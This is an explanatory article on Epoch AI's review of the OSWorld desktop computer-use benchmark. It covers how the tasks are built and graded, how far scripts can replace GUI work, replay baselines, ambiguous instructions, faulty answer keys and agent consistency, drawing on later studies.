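# Epoch AI's review of OSWorld: what the benchmark shows about AI computer use

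## What is OSWorld, and how did Epoch AI review it?

OSWorld is a benchmark that tests how well artificial intelligence systems can operate a desktop computer. Its 369 tasks are everyday jobs, such as filling in a spreadsheet, changing a browser setting or editing a picture, and all run on Ubuntu, a free Linux operating system. XLANG Lab, a research group at the University of Hong Kong, released the first version in April 2024. XLANG Lab noted in *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) that Anthropic and OpenAI were among the companies that later tested their models on it.

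In autumn 2025 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, published a review of the benchmark. The review examined what the tasks contain, how to interpret rising scores, and what it would mean for a system to saturate the benchmark. A benchmark is saturated when scores are so near the maximum that it no longer separates strong systems. By then the best scores had climbed from under 10% to almost 70%, and Epoch concluded that much of this rise reflects better computer use. A difference between two scores is still hard to interpret, because it may also come from changes to the tasks, skill at writing code, or skill at interpreting vague instructions. On Epoch's reading, a near-perfect score would show that a system can carry out simple, realistic tasks on Linux with popular open-source programs, which is much narrower than being able to use a computer in general.

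Florian Brand and Greg Burnham wrote the review, *What does OSWorld tell us about AI's ability to use computers?*, a report dated October 30, 2025, in Epoch AI's *Publications*. The full text is on Epoch AI's website, and a summary of a few paragraphs, *OSWorld*, is in its Substack newsletter.

### One task from start to finish

One OSWorld task has the instruction "Make a duplicate of the last two slides for me, please." The instruction goes to an agent, which is an AI model plus the software, called a scaffold, that lets it observe and act on a computer. The scaffold gives the model a general prompt and a view of the computer, and carries out the actions the model returns.

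Each attempt takes place on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs as a program on a real one. Testers can return it to a saved state after every attempt, and an agent that deletes the wrong folder doesn't harm the real computer. A configuration file prepares the machine before the agent begins. In the slides task, the agent finds a presentation already open in LibreOffice Impress, a free counterpart to PowerPoint. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), who introduced the benchmark in *OSWORLD*, say they wanted to reproduce work in progress because people often need help when a program is already open or something has crashed. They built 302 starting states, some with files to download and windows to resize.

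The agent then needs a view of the screen. The simplest is a screenshot of the whole desktop, by default 1,920 by 1,080 pixels. The alternative is the accessibility tree, a text list of the windows, buttons and fields on display, which operating systems provide for screen readers and similar aids. A raw tree usually contains more than a million tokens (the fragments in which language models process text), so Xie and colleagues reduced it to the type, name, text, position and size of the relevant elements. The choice of input matters a great deal because a model given a screenshot must find the right thumbnail in the image and estimate its coordinates, whereas the tree lists them as text.

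The model replies with a few lines of Python that use pyautogui, a library for controlling the mouse and keyboard from a program. The command `click(300, 540, button='right')` right-clicks at one point on the screen, and `hotkey('ctrl', 'c')` presses Ctrl+C to copy a selection. To duplicate the slides, the model might click the second-to-last thumbnail in the side panel, hold Shift while clicking the last one, and pick the duplicate command from a menu. After each action, it receives a new view of the screen. It can also reply WAIT, DONE, or FAIL, which marks the task as impossible. The attempt ends when the model replies DONE or FAIL or reaches the step limit, which was 15 in the 2024 experiments.

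Xie and colleagues formalise this loop as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of an actor that sees only part of its surroundings. The machine is in some state *s* from a set *S*. The agent receives an observation *o*, which shows only part of that state (a screenshot does not show the contents of a closed file), and chooses an action *a* from a set *A*. A transition function *T*: *S* × *A* → *S* gives the next state, and a reward function *R*: *S* × *A* → [0, 1] gives the score at the final step. Complete success earns 1, and some tasks allow a fraction for partial success.

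The reward comes from an evaluation function, a script that inspects the machine after the attempt and checks whether the agent succeeded. In OSWorld, routines called "getters" fetch the evidence and routines called "metrics" evaluate it. For most LibreOffice tasks, the script opens the finished file and either compares it with a reference copy or inspects a particular property, such as the page style. When the task is to remove Amazon's tracking data from the browser, the script retrieves the browser's cookies and looks for any that belong to Amazon. The benchmark has 134 different evaluation functions.

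How an agent reaches the final state does not affect its score. It can duplicate the slides from the menu, with a keyboard shortcut, or by writing a script that edits the presentation file, and it passes if the result is right. This is fairer than marking an agent against one recorded demonstration, which would penalise correct solutions the designers had not thought of. But Xie and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation scripts do little to check for needless damage along the way. Epoch also points out that, because the reference files are public, an agent could in principle find the answer online and download it, though Brand and Burnham knew of no case of this happening.

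### The applications and where the tasks came from

Xie and colleagues built the benchmark around eight applications and Ubuntu's basic tools. They preferred open-source software because it avoids licensing problems and because a script can more easily read its files and settings. The original set is divided as follows.

| Application | Main use | Tasks | Impossible by design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several applications together | Multi-step workflows | 101 | 1 |
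| LibreOffice Calc | Spreadsheets | 47 | 1 |
| LibreOffice Impress | Presentations | 47 | 0 |
| Chrome | Web browsing | 46 | 3 |
| GIMP | Image editing | 26 | 10 |
| Ubuntu | Files, settings, commands | 24 | 5 |
| LibreOffice Writer | Documents | 23 | 1 |
| VS Code | Writing code | 23 | 5 |
| VLC | Video and audio | 17 | 3 |
| Thunderbird | Email | 15 | 1 |

The 30 impossible tasks make up about 8% of the total. Most come from real users who asked for a feature that the program no longer has or never had. The correct reply is FAIL, so these tasks test whether an agent knows, or can find out, what the software cannot do. They are concentrated in GIMP, where they make up more than a third of the tasks.

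For the rest, the team collected questions and instructions from help forums, official guides, video tutorials, how-to sites and online courses, favouring those with many views or votes. Few of these sources cover work across several programs, so the team devised many of the workflow tasks itself. It also adapted 84 tasks from earlier benchmarks. Nine computer science students spent about 1,800 hours over three months on the whole set. Before a task was added, two people who had not written it tried it.

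Published scores usually cover 361 of OSWorld's 369 tasks. The other eight need a Google Drive account and can fail to start when the machine's network address changes or Google restricts access. On the official *OSWorld* page, the team accepts results on either set and asks testers to state which one they used. The eight tasks are about 2% of the total, so leaving them out can shift a score by a couple of points at most.

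### The scores of 2024

Xie and colleagues measured the difficulty of the tasks by giving all of them to volunteers, who were computer science students with basic software skills and had seen neither the tasks nor the programs before. The students completed 72.36% of the tasks correctly, with a median time of 111.94 seconds, though a significant number of tasks took 15 minutes or more. Accuracy was about 85% on tasks that took less than a minute and about 50% on those that took more than three minutes. Epoch suspects that many of the long times reflect students learning an unfamiliar program such as GIMP, so someone who uses these programs every day might well score higher than 72%.

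The best agent, which used OpenAI's GPT-4, scored 12.24%. It worked from the accessibility tree alone, without screenshots. No model that relied only on screenshots scored above 5.80%. Xie and colleagues examined 550 failures by agents that used GPT-4V, the version of the model that accepts images, and found that more than three quarters involved clicks that missed their target, often even though the model had a sensible plan.

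Because some tasks are impossible, an agent that replied FAIL to everything would have scored about 8%, and 21 of the paper's 26 combinations of model and input did worse. In 2024, then, the benchmark mostly showed that agents could not yet do the tasks. What separates one good score from another became a pressing question only as results improved. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official rankings, listed the top agent at 90.2% in August 2026, on the tasks as XLANG Lab revised them in July 2025.

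### How Epoch examined the tasks

Epoch's review is mainly an analysis of the test itself. One of the review's two authors read every task and judged whether an agent could complete it with only a terminal, a text window for controlling the computer with typed commands. If not, the author judged whether commands and Python scripts could replace much of the intended work in the graphical interface (GUI), the windows, menus and buttons that a person operates by mouse and keyboard. The author also checked whether each task contained an error serious enough to make it invalid. The other author then gave a second opinion on a random sample of these decisions. Unless otherwise noted, the article's percentages are based on the rates at which the two agreed.

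It was worth having Epoch's first reader review every task, because a reviewer who samples 50 can easily miss or overstate a problem that affects one in 20. The second reader's check is a weaker safeguard because it covered only part of the set. Brand and Burnham estimate that about 15% of tasks need only a terminal, a further 30% are open to scripting, and about 10% have serious errors. These estimates are careful but rounded, and readers can't attach a margin of error to them because Brand and Burnham do not report how large the second reader's sample was or how often the two readers disagreed.

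Some of the review's findings required more judgement than others. Anyone can check whether a figure in an answer key is wrong by recomputing it. Whether a script could replace "much" of the mouse work is a matter of degree, and competent people might disagree. Unclear instructions required the most judgement. The authors sometimes disagreed about whether an instruction was fatally ambiguous, and they noticed that those who knew the conventions of slides, images or code better were less likely to think so. For that reason, they did not give a direct count of ambiguous tasks.

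Brand and Burnham reviewed a recent version of OSWorld, which included the July 2025 corrections to many tasks and evaluation functions. The 2024 human and agent results come from the original version, so a flaw that affected a student's result in 2024 may have been fixed before Epoch's review.

The categories for terminal use and scripting describe what a task permits, so an agent may still click through menus on a task it could finish with one typed command. Epoch looked at records of agents at work and found that some agents installed software for editing spreadsheets by script, but it did not count how often this happened.

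## What computer skills do the tasks require?

Most OSWorld tasks need only a few actions from someone who knows the program. In *OSWorld-Human*, Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang (2026) counted the fewest clicks, text entries and keyboard shortcuts a person would need for each of the 369 tasks. Two computer science graduate students took the steps from the forum answer or guide that a task was based on and carried them out on OSWorld's virtual machine. If a task had no clear source, they worked out the steps themselves and compared them with the reference answer. They then checked each other's work, and every sequence had to pass the task's evaluation function.

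The students avoided scripts, except in tasks about Ubuntu itself or where the source used one, because they did not expect a typical user to write code. Their counts are therefore for someone working in the GUI who already knows where everything is, and a newcomer who has to search for menus would need more actions.

Based on these counts, Epoch AI reports a median of 6 actions per task. About 12% of tasks need more than 20 actions, and only 5% need more than 50. In one six-action task, a picture is open in GIMP and the agent must fill the background layer with green without changing the object in front. In a 104-action task, a teacher asks the agent to grade the remaining students' multiple-choice English exams against the answer key and enter detailed scores in a spreadsheet. No single action is difficult, but the agent has to read every paper and keep track of its progress.

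Longer tasks are harder because each action is another chance to make a mistake. An agent that gets each action right 98% of the time and never recovers from an error would finish a 6-action task 89% of the time and a 104-action task 12% of the time. Epoch nevertheless doubts that task length explains much of the difference between models, because few tasks are long.

Later results fit that view. In *CUA-Universe*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.5 attempt 244 OSWorld tasks through the GUI alone and graded it with OSWorld's evaluation functions. The model completed 83% of the LibreOffice Calc tasks, which have the highest average action count of any program in OSWorld-Human (13.2), but only 54% of the GIMP tasks, which have the lowest (2.8). Many of the GIMP tasks are impossible, which makes them hard for reasons unrelated to length.

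Task length could still matter among the very best agents. The longer tasks make up 12% of the benchmark, or about 43 tasks, and an agent that scores 90% fails only about 36. Even so, OSWorld contains little sustained work compared with OSWorld 2.0, the same laboratory's later benchmark. A skilled person takes a median of about 1.6 hours per task there, according to Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* page.

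### Doing the work from a terminal

Roughly 55 tasks (15%) need only a terminal, and scripts can replace much of the GUI work in roughly 110 more (30%). Almost half of the benchmark therefore requires little or no GUI use, which surprised Brand and Burnham.

Some of these tasks ask for the terminal. In one, LibreOffice Writer has frozen and the user wants to force it to quit from the command line. Others leave the method open. In one of these, the user wants to install a VS Code extension from a file on the machine. The agent could open the Extensions panel in the GUI, choose the option to install from a file, and select the file, or it could run a single command in the terminal, `code --install-extension /home/user/test.vsix`. Either way, the extension is installed and the agent passes.

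In one spreadsheet task, a script can replace only part of the GUI work. A sheet is open in LibreOffice Calc, and the agent is told to fill every blank cell in the range B1:E30 with the value from the cell above. With mouse and keyboard, a person could select a filled cell and the blanks beneath it, press Ctrl+D to copy the value down, and repeat this for each gap. A short script could instead open the file with openpyxl, a Python library for editing spreadsheets, go down each column, copy the value from above into each empty cell, and save the file. The agent would still need the desktop to find out which file the user means.

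Mixing scripts with the graphical interface creates problems, because a program may keep displaying an old version of a file after a script has changed it. *WeaveBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that corrected a document through the terminal and then saw the old text in LibreOffice. It concluded that its edit had failed, tried again, and overwrote the corrected file with an outdated version.

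Agents sometimes use scripts even when their scaffold has no tool for running code. Epoch AI shows Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 installing openpyxl and pandas, a Python library for handling tables, during a task that involved collecting contact details from several documents. Epoch did not count such cases. One later agent, whose scaffold offered terminal commands from the start, used them for 40.7% of its actions on OSWorld-Verified and scored 79.5%, according to *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026).

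### Does a high score require skill with the GUI?

Writing scripts is also a computer skill. Someone who wants a tidy spreadsheet will rarely mind if a script tidied it, and a script may be faster and more accurate than clicking through the task by hand. Epoch's finding therefore limits what an OSWorld score can show about GUI use, but it is a much weaker objection to using OSWorld to test whether agents get work done.

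An agent could do well on OSWorld's spreadsheet tasks by writing scripts and still struggle with jobs that are hard to do through the terminal. Such jobs may involve judging the layout of a drawing, responding to a dialog box, or using a program that accepts no commands.

The official rankings separate agents with a coding channel, which lets them run code directly, from agents without one. In Yutori's August 2026 copy of the rankings, the best agent with a coding channel scored 90.2%, and the best without one, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 86.0%. The gap was wider among entries dated before Epoch's review that made one attempt per task, where the best scores were 63.4% with a coding channel and 56.0% without.

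These comparisons do not isolate the effect of code. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 72.1% without a coding channel and 81.5% inside Pointer Agent, a scaffold that has one, but the scaffold may have helped in other ways. An agent without a coding channel can also still run commands by opening a terminal window with the mouse and typing them. Xie and colleagues note that some tasks require the machine's administrator password.

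In a more controlled comparison, Shi and colleagues gave each model the same 244 tasks twice, first with the GUI alone and then with terminal commands added. GPT-5.5 rose from 66.8% to 68.0%, ByteDance's Seed2.1 Pro from 55.7% to 59.0%, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 from 53.7% to 54.5%, gains of two to eight tasks. A much smaller model, which Shi and colleagues had trained to combine the two methods, rose from 23.4% to 40.2%. Access to commands thus helped far more when a model had learned when to use them. The test may understate the value of commands across the whole benchmark because it left out the Ubuntu tasks and those that span several applications.

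Li and colleagues compared two GPT-5.5 agents on the OSWorld tasks. One worked only through the terminal and code, without screenshots, while the other, a GUI agent, used only screenshots, mouse and keyboard. The terminal agent completed 79.1% of the tasks and the GUI agent 77.3%. The terminal agent also needed about half as many steps.

| Application | Terminal only: passed | GUI only: passed | Terminal only: steps | GUI only: steps |
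|---|---|---|---|---|
| LibreOffice Calc | 91.5% | 89.4% | 9.8 | 30.3 |
| LibreOffice Impress | 89.4% | 82.6% | 12.1 | 27.7 |
| VS Code | 82.6% | 72.7% | 7.0 | 13.8 |
| Several applications | 79.2% | 83.7% | 16.4 | 42.3 |
| LibreOffice Writer | 78.3% | 87.0% | 11.3 | 27.6 |
| VLC | 76.5% | 70.6% | 12.0 | 13.3 |
| Thunderbird | 73.3% | 78.6% | 19.7 | 27.9 |
| Chrome | 72.5% | 70.2% | 24.2 | 28.2 |
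| Ubuntu | 70.8% | 69.6% | 6.6 | 10.6 |
| GIMP | 57.7% | 42.3% | 17.9 | 24.7 |

The terminal agent scored 79.1%, far above the 15% of tasks that Epoch classed as possible with a terminal alone. Part of the gap arose because the agent could control the browser through code and because Li and colleagues used an AI judge in place of OSWorld's evaluation functions. The judge gave credit for achieving what the user wanted by any route, even when the machine was not in the exact state that OSWorld's script checks for. The agent would probably fail some of those tasks under the official scripts. Still, the result suggests that Epoch's estimate is too low for a recent model that is good at writing code.

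Commands work less well on some other sets of desktop tasks. *GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on 440 tasks in 18 applications. The best GUI agent completed 59.1% and the best terminal agent 48.2%. The terminal agents relied on ready-made commands for each program, and success rose to 69.3% after the researchers used the tasks' graders to find and fill gaps in those commands. In *OpenComputer* (2026), GUI agents also passed more often on 343 shared tasks, but the terminal agent was faster, averaging 141 seconds per task against 288 and 622 for two GUI agents.

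Li and colleagues also wrote 114 tasks that require both methods, such as spotting a fault in a running game and then correcting its code. No model completed more than 3.5% of them using only one method. In the same scaffold, the best model completed 35.1% using both. OSWorld seldom requires agents to combine the two, so a high score is weak evidence that they can.

### Replaying actions without seeing the screen

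In May 2026, researchers at Meta showed that a program can match a leading model's OSWorld score without looking at the screen. In *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026) recorded the actions Claude Opus 4.6 took when it completed a task. A script of about one megabyte then repeated those clicks and keystrokes in the same order. The script scored 71.1% and the model scored 70.6%, a difference of about two tasks.

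The script works because each OSWorld task begins from the same saved state, so repeating a click that selected the right slide will select it again. The script needs only one successful recording for each task, however many attempts it takes to get one.

This makes the script's expected score equal to pass@k, the share of tasks on which an agent succeeds at least once in *k* attempts. Suppose an agent has probability *p* of completing a task on any one attempt. The probability that it fails *k* independent attempts in a row is (1 − *p*)^*k*. The probability that at least one attempt succeeds, and so provides a recording to replay, is:

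1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

An agent with a 50% chance of success per attempt has a 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts. Averaging the chance of at least one success over all the tasks gives both pass@k and the script's expected score. With one attempt per task, this average is the agent's ordinary score. With enough attempts, even a poor agent can supply recordings for almost every task. An agent with a 10% chance per attempt has about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once in 22 attempts.

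The proof assumes that the same actions always have the same effect. This is only approximately true of OSWorld, because some tasks use live websites, and programs do not always respond at the same speed.

The experiment exposes a weakness of fixed tasks, but it does not show that Claude or any other model has memorised them. The researchers gave the script its recordings, whereas the model had to find a working sequence by looking at the screen. D'Oro and colleagues warn, however, that training on successful recordings could raise a model's score without improving its ability to read a screen.

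Varying the starting state removes most of the script's advantage. The same researchers built a benchmark of mobile applications in which the stored data, visual style and opening screen change between attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 45.7% on it, and the replay script scored 6.9%. The script could still do simple tasks such as logging out, where the button stays in the same place, but it failed almost every task that involved searching or filtering data.

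### Clicking errors and longer chains of work

Clicking in the wrong place was the main weakness of the 2024 agents, and it remained a problem in some later ones. Abhyankar and colleagues studied GTA1, an agent in which one model plans each action and a smaller model chooses the screen coordinates. In 23% of its failures on a sample of 39 tasks, the plan was right but the coordinates were wrong, and the agent kept repeating the step. When asked to make Bing the default search engine, GTA1 wasted 72 of its 100 steps in such loops.

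OSWorld's pass or fail result does not show where an attempt went wrong. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addressed this with 305 new tasks divided into 2,814 subgoals. The agent must complete each task's subgoals, about nine on average, in order. An AI judge reads the record of each attempt and decides which subgoals the agent completed. Its decisions matched human labels for 94.1% of subgoals, close to an independent human reviewer's 95.6%.

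Claude Opus 5 completed every feasible subgoal in 75.7% of OSWorld-Pro tasks and scored 83.4% on OSWorld. The two figures come from different tasks and grading methods, so the gap does not mean that some of its OSWorld passes were found to be wrong on closer inspection. OSWorld-Pro tasks also use more programs, averaging 3.45 per task compared with 1.34 in OSWorld.

The gap was much larger for MiniMax M3, an open-weight model. It scored 75.2% on OSWorld, only eight points behind Claude Opus 5, but 28.9% on OSWorld-Pro. Two agents with fairly similar OSWorld scores can therefore perform very differently on longer tasks.

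Clicking accounts for part of that difference. Wang and colleagues calculated how often each kind of action moved an agent closer to a feasible subgoal. Clicks did so 89.0% of the time for Claude Opus 5 and 86.9% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 41.9% for Kimi K3, 39.0% for MiniMax M3 and 29.6% for Qwen 3.5 122B. MiniMax M3 often missed its target, for example when it tried to click the X to close a window. Accurate clicks on the wrong button also lower the percentage, so a low score can reflect poor planning as well as poor aim.

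Stronger models had more trouble with dragging and moving the pointer. Only 73.9% of Claude Opus 5's drags and pointer movements made progress, and only 44.9% of Claude Sonnet 5's did. Strong models could also waste effort without failing. In one attempt, Wang and colleagues saw Claude Opus 5 take 59 steps in a row that had nothing to do with the goal.

### Does it matter that the tasks run on Linux?

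OSWorld uses Ubuntu and LibreOffice, but far more people use Windows and Microsoft Office, where the exact steps for the same job differ. Epoch AI considers this a minor problem, though it would normally worry that such a mismatch makes a score a poor guide to practical usefulness. If developers concentrate on the most popular systems, their models may be better at everyday office work than their OSWorld scores suggest. Epoch also suspects the major developers train on data from every operating system they can. Some of OSWorld's programs, such as Chrome and VS Code, are also common on Windows and Mac.

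There is some evidence that skill carries over between operating systems. Epoch cites an experiment in which agents trained on data from two systems did better on one of them than agents trained on that system alone. The transfer was incomplete, since agents trained on only one system did worse on the other than agents trained on it directly.

OSWorld-Pro offers a further test, because 79 of its tasks run on less familiar versions of Linux or with different desktop designs. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 78.5% of these, compared with 74.8% overall, and Claude Opus 5 completed 74.7%, compared with 75.7% overall. Other models did much worse on these tasks than overall. Claude Opus 4.8, the top scorer overall, completed 68.4% compared with 77.7%, Claude Sonnet 5 60.8% compared with 76.4%, and MiniMax M3 10.1% compared with 28.9%. These tasks also differ from the rest in other ways, so the change of system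 may not explain all of these gaps. The results support Epoch's view for some leading models but not for others. Neither these results nor the main OSWorld score measures performance on Windows directly. Xie and colleagues wrote 43 Windows tasks, but these require an activated copy of Windows and do not count towards the score.

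## How much depends on guessing the instruction or on faulty grading?

Epoch AI found many OSWorld instructions ambiguous at first reading. After a closer look, it could usually make a reasonable guess about what the user wanted, and that guess often matched the answer key. But making the guess often seemed to be by far the hardest part of the task.

The review's main example is a task in LibreOffice Impress. The user wants the first textbox aligned to the right on slide 3, to the centre on slide 4 and to the left on slide 5. "Align" could mean shifting the text inside the box or moving the box itself across the slide. One of the review's authors thought the instruction was ambiguous, while the other thought the word more naturally referred to the text.

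On two of the slides, the textbox also belongs to a group, which is several boxes joined into one object. "The first textbox" might then mean the top box alone or every box in the group. The user might also want to move the whole group and leave the text as it is. One author considered the instruction fatally ambiguous. The other guessed that the agent should align only the text in the top box, which is what the answer key requires.

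Each of these readings takes only a few actions to carry out, and an agent that can carry out one can probably carry out the rest. An agent could therefore know Impress well and still fail by choosing the wrong reading, so Epoch treats interpretation as a separate skill from using the program.

### Real requests are vague too

Epoch accepts that this vagueness is realistic and that a good assistant should be able to guess sensibly. One author recalls an early job under a manager who gave vague instructions for formatting presentations and was upset when the results were not what he had in mind.

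Better software will not eliminate such requests. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) argues that people cannot list in advance everything that might matter to them and often leave out what seems obvious. It also supports Epoch's distinction, because a request can be ill-posed even for an assistant that can carry out every reading of it.

An OSWorld agent can't ask which reading is intended or show a draft and correct it, as an employee could with a manager, and its evaluation function accepts only the outcomes that the task's writers allowed for. Guessing well is therefore a useful skill on OSWorld when the intended reading is the one most users would have in mind. The textbox task is defensible on these grounds because people who know slide conventions tend to find such instructions clearer. Convention helps less with some examples XLANG Lab collected,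 such as GIMP tasks that confuse resizing an image with resizing one of its layers.

### How many tasks are ambiguous?

Epoch did not count the ambiguous tasks, but it suggested that ambiguity affects at most 28% of tasks, because the students in the 2024 study completed 72%. The true share could be higher, because people can correctly guess what an ambiguous instruction means, as one of the review's authors did with the textboxes.

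Suppose that a share *a* of the tasks is ambiguous and that a person picks the intended reading with probability *g*. Ambiguity then causes failures on a share *a*(1 − *g*) of all tasks. Even if it caused every one of the students' failures, the share of ambiguous tasks would be:

*a* = 0.28 / (1 − *g*)

The upper limit on the share of ambiguous tasks is 28% only if people never guess correctly. If they guess correctly half the time, 56% of the tasks could be ambiguous, and if they guess correctly 72% of the time, all of them could be. Applying the same reasoning to the best agent's score of 90.2% in August 2026 would lower the limit to about 10%, and each better agent would lower it further even if nobody changed an instruction.

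Judging by the human score, ambiguity caused the students to fail at most 28% of tasks, and probably far fewer. Epoch notes that Xie and colleagues did not analyse the causes of human error, and it assumes that low motivation and invalid tasks also played a part. In *AndroidWorld* (2024), a similar benchmark for phones, two software engineers attempted the tasks once each. Most of their errors came from misreading the task or from small slips such as typing the wrong file extension, and the rest came from unfamiliar screens. The study did not separate misreading from carelessness.

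### What happens when the instructions are clearer?

A better way to measure the effect of vague instructions is to rewrite them and run the same agents again. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) did this for all 361 tasks in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*. They gave GPT-5 each instruction, a screenshot of the starting state and the evaluation code. GPT-5 had to add only the details that the code checks but the instruction leaves out, in a natural tone and without turning the request into a list of steps.

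The researchers then looked for rewrites that had changed success rates sharply and corrected 25 of them by hand. Twenty had made the task impossible and five had made it trivial. In one of the trivial cases, the user wanted the forum discussion with the most replies, and GPT-5 had included that discussion's address in the instruction.

Three models attempted every task three times with each version of the instructions. GPT-5 ran inside a scaffold called Agent S3.

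| Model | One attempt: original | One attempt: rewritten | All three attempts: original | All three attempts: rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with Agent S3 | 57.6% | 68.1% | 45.4% | 57.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% | 73.1% | 61.2% | 67.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 50.8% | 55.5% | 35.7% | 38.2% |

With the rewritten instructions, GPT-5 completed about 38 more tasks on a single attempt, Kimi about 17 more and Claude about 10 more. Claude led GPT-5 by 12.6 points with the original instructions but by only 5.0 with the rewritten ones, so more than half of its lead depended on details that the original instructions left out. Its lead over Kimi fell only slightly, from 19.4 points to 17.6. The share of a gap that comes from interpreting the instructions therefore varies between pairs of models, and readers cannot work it out from OSWorld scores alone.

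Clearer language does not explain all of these gains, because the rewrites drew on the evaluation scripts and so revealed hidden requirements. In one task, a user wants the addresses of five self-service machines in Shenzhen, but the evaluation function mistakenly accepts only a document with exactly three entries. Changing the instruction to three addresses raised success from none of three attempts to all three. The original request was clear about the number, so the rewrite had worked around a faulty grader.

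Other rewrites made the work easier. One task asks the agent to add the AI researcher Yann LeCun to a spreadsheet, using data from Google Scholar. The new version gave the address of his profile, named the six columns to fill and explained which publication to choose. Success rose from 0% to 100%, but some of the earlier attempts had got stuck while searching the web, a problem unrelated to ambiguity.

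Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues also tested feedback after a failure by letting an agent retry a task up to five times. In one condition the agent learned only that it had failed, and in the other a language model played the user and explained what was wrong. The explanation raised success from 64.5% to 73.0% for GPT-5, from 73.2% to 77.4% for Claude and from 62.3% to 72.7% for Kimi. Since both conditions allowed the same number of retries, the difference comes from what the feedback contained.

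Three of the failed attempts show what kind of help this was:

- Kimi had to add the note "APP" to a slide. It added a comment, but the script looked for speaker notes, the text that a presenter sees below the slide. Both are sensible readings of "note".
- GPT-5 had to make Times New Roman the default font. It changed the default for the open document, and the script checked the default for all new documents.
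- Claude had to turn off a setting called "Dim screen when inactive". It did so, but the script checked a different setting, which controls how long the computer waits before it counts as inactive.

The researchers present all three as ambiguous instructions. That fits the first two, but in the third the user named a setting and Claude changed the one that most closely matches the name, so the grading script seems to be at fault. The experiments therefore measure the combined effect of vague instructions and poor grading. They still show that missing information makes some agents fail many tasks they could otherwise complete.

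### Completing a task once and completing it every time

An agent may also get the same task right on one attempt and wrong on the next. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues ran GPT-5 with Agent S3 ten times on each task, using the original instructions. It succeeded at least once on about 78% of the tasks (pass@10), but all ten times on only about 36% (pass^10).

If the agent had the same 57.6% chance of completing every task, and attempts were independent, it would complete nearly all tasks at least once in ten attempts but fewer than 1% of them (0.576^10) all ten times. The real results are much less extreme because the agent's chance of success varies by task. It completed about 36% of tasks on every attempt, about 22% on none, and the remaining 42% on only some.

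Ambiguity could explain part of this inconsistency, since an agent may interpret the same instruction differently on different attempts. The rewritten instructions made all three models more consistent, although the gain for Kimi was not statistically significant. But much of the inconsistency remained. With the rewritten instructions, GPT-5 completed 68.1% of the tasks on an average attempt and 57.6% on all three attempts.

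Some of the rest comes from agents reacting to irrelevant details. When the researchers changed only the desktop's appearance and time zone for two of the three attempts, the share of tasks that Claude completed every time fell from 61.2% to 55.7%. Planning also matters, since giving GPT-5 a plan drawn from its earlier attempts, and refining it once, raised its three-attempt result from 57.6% to 65.1%, though the same method did not help Claude. A score based on one attempt per task is thus a fair estimate of an agent's average success, but a poor guide to which tasks a user could rely on the agent to complete.

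### Tasks with serious errors

The 10% or so of tasks that Epoch judged invalid come to roughly 36, which it considers a normal rate for an AI benchmark. The errors are of several kinds:

- **A wrong answer key.** One task asks for code that finds the "medium price" in a table after filling the empty values with the average. The key gives 24.93, but Epoch's own calculation gave 25.27.
- **A check that is too strict.** A user wants to see rental cars at Boston's Logan airport from the 10th to the 11th of next month. The script also requires a time of 12 PM on both days, which the user never mentioned.
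- **A check that is too lax.** A spreadsheet is open at 260% zoom and the user asks to zoom out "a little bit". The script accepts any reduction, so an agent passes even if it shrinks the sheet to an unreadable 10%.
- **An instruction beyond repair.** A user asks which films from the "IMDB Top 30 list" they have not yet seen. Epoch could not work out which list this is.

In a few other tasks, the user doesn't ask for any action. One user says that Chrome always opens an unwanted site and asks, "What should I do?" A helpful person might answer the question, but the agent passes only if it changes the browser's settings.

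These errors can push scores up or down. A wrong answer key or an overly strict check fails agents that did good work, while a lax check passes agents that did not. An error rate of 10% therefore does not mean that scores are 10 points too low.

A later automated audit, *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026), reached a somewhat higher figure. Claude Opus 4.7 read the instruction, files and grading code of all 369 tasks in OSWorld-Verified. For each task, it judged whether most of a group of five experienced developers would produce something the tests accept if given only the instruction. It reported a major problem in 60 tasks (16%) and only minor problems in another 75 (20%). A minor problem is one that a competent person can overcome with some effort, though others may choose a reasonable reading that the tests reject.

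The auditor makes mistakes. When people checked 56 of its major findings from 12 benchmarks, including this one, they fully confirmed 73% and at least partly confirmed 91%. If those rates held for OSWorld, about 12% to 15% of its tasks would have a major problem, which is close to Epoch's estimate. The major and minor problems the auditor reported cover 37% of the tasks. This is another reason to doubt that 28% is a safe upper limit, although the 37% includes faults in the grading and the virtual machine as well as ambiguous instructions.

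### How often do agents fail unfairly?

Reading the tasks can reveal a faulty check, but not how often that check wrongly fails an agent. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) instead examined 57 failed attempts at OSWorld-Verified tasks by three agents. Two AI models reviewed the full record of each attempt, including the screenshots. Two groups of people then independently judged every case on which the models disagreed and a sample of the rest.

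They concluded that 47 of the 57 failures were genuine and 10 (17.5%) were undeserved. In eight of those 10, the agent had found a valid solution that the script rejected. In the other two, the task itself was broken. One of these asked for the battery percentage, but the virtual machine had no battery information.

This figure comes from only 57 attempts, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 10% to 29%. The judgements were also difficult. On the 104 attempts that people reviewed across all five benchmarks in the study, the share of failures considered undeserved ranged from 7.7% to 20.2%, depending on the judge.

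The 17.5% is a share of failures and Epoch's 10% is a share of tasks, so the two figures don't contradict each other. For an agent that fails 40% of the benchmark, 17.5% of its failures would be 7% of all tasks. The share of failures that are undeserved also depends on how good the agent is. If 5% of tasks always ended in an undeserved failure, they would make up a tenth of the failures of an agent that scores 50%, but half of the failures of one that scores 90%. The same number of bad tasks therefore matters more in comparisons between the best agents.

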